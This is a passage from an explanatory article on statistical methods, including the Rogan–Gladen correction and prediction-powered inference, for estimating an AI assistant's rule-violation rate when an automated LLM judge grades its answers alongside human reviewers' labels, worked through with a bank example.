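The three terms under the square root are the uncertainties in the flag rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Dividing by 1 − m − f increases the combined uncertainty, roughly doubling it for the bank's judge.

A judge can look perfect by luck on a small sample, so the full method first adjusts the counts. It adds one catch and one miss to the labelled violations, one correct pass and one false alarm to the labelled compliant answers, and about two flags and two passes to the test results. It then shifts the centre of the interval by 7.7 × [v × m(1 − m)/A − (1 − v) × f(1 − f)/B], using the adjusted figures.

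The next table uses the full method. It assumes that the bank takes m and f from its 200 labelled answers, then runs separate tests in which the judge again flags 8%. The middle column is calculated as if the judge's verdicts were all correct.

| New answers graded by the judge | Interval if the judge were perfect | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% to 12.6% | 0.4% to 22.6% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% to 9.3% | 2.5% to 17.2% |
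| 20,000 | 7.6% to 8.4% | 2.8% to 16.6% |
| Unlimited | 8.0% | 2.8% to 16.5% |

Running more automated tests reduces only the first term in the formula, so going beyond 2,000 tests adds almost no precision. The uncorrected interval, however, keeps narrowing around the wrong rate, and by 2,000 tests it already excludes the true rate of 10%.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, even though the miss rate looks weaker, because compliant answers are so common that a small error in the false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between compliant answers and violations. For this judge, it works out to about three compliant answers for each violation. The bank must not pick its labelled violations from the answers the judge flagged, because that set would contain no misses.

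The formula also assumes that the test answers are independent. If the bank runs each of 200 prompts ten times, it gets less information than it would from 2,000 separate prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. It repeatedly resampled whole papers, with all their comments, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. The bank could resample whole prompts in the same way. That study is a favourable case for the correction. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the divisor was 0.84 and increased the uncertainty very little.

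### When reviewers do better without the judge

The bank can estimate the violation rate directly from the reviewers' 200 labels, without the judge. The reviewers found 20 violations, which gives an interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%. The corrected interval would be much wider than this even if the bank ran unlimited automated tests. To estimate the violation rate to within two percentage points, the bank would need about 860 labels if it used them directly, and about 2,400 if it used them to correct this judge.

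Lee and colleagues work out when the comparison goes the other way. With many labels and unlimited automated tests, the corrected judge is more precise than the labels alone if

v(1 − v) × (1 − m − f)² > v × m(1 − m) + (1 − v) × f(1 − f)

The bank's judge fails this condition at every violation rate. For a judge with equal error rates to meet it, both rates must be below 14.6% when 50% of answers are violations, 7.1% when 10% are, and 1.9% when 2% are. When violations are rare, misses matter less than false alarms. At a violation rate of 5%, a judge that misses 20% of violations can meet the condition if it falsely flags no more than about 2% of compliant answers.

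Few judges have shown error rates that low on realistic work. Of the five judges in Liu and colleagues' audit, none would meet the condition at a violation rate of 5%, and only Claude Opus 4.7 would at 10%, by a small margin. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none qualified. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. Preferences are harder to predict than violations of a clear rule, so a good judge with a well-written rubric might do better than either result suggests.

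The correction can also make a comparison worse. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six chatbots correctly in 86% of trials, but the corrected figures did so in only 46%, because the noise from the small labelled set outweighed the reduction in bias. For Gemini 3 Flash, though, the correction raised the share of correct rankings from 0% to 37%. The bank's judge shows the same trade-off between bias and noise. Its raw flag rate is two points too low, while the corrected rate would typically be off by about 3.5 points in either direction. The correction does provide an interval that reflects how wrong the corrected rate could be.

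*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to a launch threshold. Its test converts the largest acceptable violation rate into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty. The result is a cutoff that an assistant at the limit would have only about a 5% chance of passing. If the limit is 5% violations, the bank's judge would be expected to flag 5.7% of answers from an assistant at the limit. With 2,000 tests and the existing 200 labels, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the cutoff to 3.2%. But this judge flags 3.3% of the answers from an assistant that never breaks the rule, so a perfect assistant would fail more often than not. Reviewers who read 200 of the new answers themselves could approve the assistant if they found four violations or fewer.

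This is a reason to collect more labels or find a better judge, not to drop the safety margin. Feng and colleagues recommend using one set of labels to choose the judge and another to measure its error rates, because the chosen judge tends to look more accurate on the labels used to choose it. They also warn that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety tests.

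### Prediction-powered inference

A different method, prediction-powered inference, uses the reviewers' labels as the main evidence and the judge to make the estimate more precise. It takes the judge's flag rate on a large set of answers and adds the difference between the reviewers' violation rate and the judge's flag rate on a small random sample. In the bank's sample, reviewers called 10% of answers violations and the judge flagged 8%, so the method adds two percentage points. If the judge flags 7% of 2,000 new answers, the estimated violation rate is 9%.

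A tuned version gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate:

estimate = reviewers' rate + λ × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate on the labelled sample)

For the bank's judge, the best value of λ is about 0.57, and the estimate would be 10% + 0.57 × (7% − 8%) = 9.4%. A useless judge would get a λ of zero, leaving the reviewers' figure unchanged. A bad judge can therefore do little harm to this estimate, whereas in the Rogan–Gladen correction it makes the divisor small and the result unstable.

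Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, the tuned version is at least as precise as the plain one, and the plain one is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The table uses their formulas to show approximately how many randomly chosen labels the bank would need to estimate a violation rate of 10% to within two percentage points, if automated tests are unlimited.

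| Method | The bank's judge | A judge that misses 10% and falsely flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 860 | 860 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2,400 | 220 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 760 | 180 |
| Tuned version | 630 | 170 |

All three methods save most of the reviewers' work when the judge is good, and the choice between them then hardly matters. With the bank's present judge, even the best method saves only about a quarter of that work.

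Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using a different random tenth of the votes as labels. Intervals from the raw verdicts should have contained the true result 90% of the time, but for several combinations of judge and data they never did. The tuned method came close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But applying the usual formula to the 41 to 49 labels in each sample, without the judges, would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing. Their verdicts were often little better than chance, which makes this a hard test for any method.

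Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) argue in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't help more than doubling the number of human labels would. In their experiments, judges saved fewer labels than this limit allows. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is better at recognising fund recommendations than the assistant is at avoiding them. That is plausible for a narrow rule, but the bank has to use human labels to show it.

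### Labels from a different mix of answers

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the answers under test. The bank's labelled answers may not be one, because violations are rare and the bank has good reason to collect extra examples of them. Suppose reviewers marked half of the labelled answers as violations. The judge would flag about 27% of the same set, so the method would add about 23 points to every later flag rate. If the judge then flagged 8% of answers in a test where the true violation rate was 10%, the method would estimate 31%.

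The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 10%, because the miss rate and the false-alarm rate each describe one kind of answer and don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues present this as the main reason to prefer the correction, and their simulations show no bias when the labelled set and the test set have different shares of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms the advantage, although it promotes a competing method. When the mix of labels changed, the correction's bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the competing method's bias reached 14 points. The correction was less precise, however, with intervals about nine times wider.

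The claim depends on the judge's error rates being the same on the test answers as on the labelled ones, and experiments that change an answer's style show that they can differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a severe case on multiple-choice biology questions, where, with Mistral Large as the judge, the divisor in the correction was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the inputs by about eleven. On these questions, applying the judge's error rates for one model's answers to the other's led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

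As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest, but do not test, measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's result and combining them. This would help if length caused the difference, but every group needs its own labelled violations. If the bank can draw a new random sample instead, prediction-powered inference avoids the problem, because the labels then come from the answers being tested. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. Reviewers who find a bad answer and then look for similar ones to label would break this assumption.

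### Sending doubtful answers to reviewers

A judge could decide the easy cases and leave the rest to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) estimate a judge's confidence in each verdict and accept only verdicts whose confidence is above a cutoff, which they set so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. Their system passes uncertain cases from a cheap model to a stronger one. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

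The bank could send the remaining fifth, about 400 answers in a test of 2,000, to its compliance staff. But when violations are rare, a guarantee of agreement has the same weakness as raw agreement, because a judge that confidently passes everything can satisfy it without sending anything to reviewers. The bank would need to set the cutoff using only violations, so that the guarantee limits the miss rate.

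Escalation also finds only the answers that a judge is unsure about, and the dangerous misses may be violations that it passes with confidence.

### Reading a sample of the answers that passed

Reviewers can find those misses by checking a random sample of the answers the judge passes. They can also use the sample to measure directly the share of passed answers that break the rule, which is vm / (1 − r). For the bank, this share is 10 out of 184, or 5.4%.

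Suppose the judge grades 2,000 new answers and flags 160. Reviewers read all 160 and find 100 violations. They also read 300 answers chosen at random from the 1,840 that passed, and find 16 violations. At that rate, all the passes would contain about 98 violations, so the estimated total is 198, or 9.9% of the 2,000 answers.

This estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 points, only slightly better than the 2.7 points reviewers would get from reading 460 randomly chosen answers. The larger benefit is that they see 116 violations instead of about 46, and 16 of those show the developers what the judge overlooks. The bank also learns that its judge still misses about half of all violations, without relying on how the judge performed on the last version of the assistant.

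If reviewers found no violations in the 300 passes, the bank could conclude that probably fewer than 1% of the passed answers break the rule. This conclusion relies on people having checked the answers, and on how accurate they were. A judge flagging nothing in 300 tests would not be enough to support it, though people are tempted to draw the same conclusion.

### Whether cheap grading gives false confidence

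The argument against automated grading is that it produces impressive numbers from weak evidence. A report of "20,000 tests, 92% passed" looks much stronger than one of 200 answers that somebody read. The calculations above support this argument when the judge is unchecked. Its 20,000 verdicts give a violation rate between 7.6% and 8.4% when the true rate is 10%, while the 200 human labels give a wider range that includes 10%. The usual margin of error covers only sampling error, which a large number of automated tests already makes small.

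Price makes this worse because the most useful evidence, trusted labels, is also the most expensive. Published figures are sparse and don't establish how much more a compliance officer's verdict costs than a judge's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* puts its trusted reference labels at about 16 times the price of its judge scores. At that ratio, increasing the bank's automated tests from 2,000 to 20,000 would cost as much as 1,125 labels. The extra tests would narrow the corrected interval by about one point. Using the extra labels directly, together with the existing 200, would give an estimate of the violation rate to within 1.6 points. An expert's verdict probably costs more than 16 judge calls, which makes it more tempting to buy tests instead. Strong judges can be expensive too. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of the cost.

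The best reply is that reviewers working without the judge would miss far more violations. Suppose the assistant recommends a fund in one conversation out of 1,000. Reviewers who read 200 answers have only an 18% chance of seeing one that does. In 20,000 conversations there would be about 20, and the bank's mediocre judge would flag ten of them, along with about 670 compliant answers. Reviewers would find ten violations by reading those 680 or so flagged answers, but probably one or none by reading the same number chosen at random. The judge also makes it practical to test many topics and customer types, and to repeat the test for each version of the assistant.

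A small human sample can produce false confidence too. If reviewers read 50 answers and find no violations, the violation rate could still be almost 6%, and reviewers who were tired or too lenient may have missed some. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations and falsely flags 1% of compliant answers, and the bank has measured those rates on suitable answers. Combining that judge with human labels gives an estimate about as accurate as one from five times as many human labels alone. Without the judge, the bank would get a less accurate estimate for the same money.

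The objection therefore applies to unchecked pass rates, but not to automated grading in general. The reply to it doesn't justify removing the human reviewers, because every favourable figure in that reply depends on their labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human ratings a study needs alongside a judge's, accepts replacing human raters with a judge where stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment. No one has measured how often companies trust unchecked pass rates too much.
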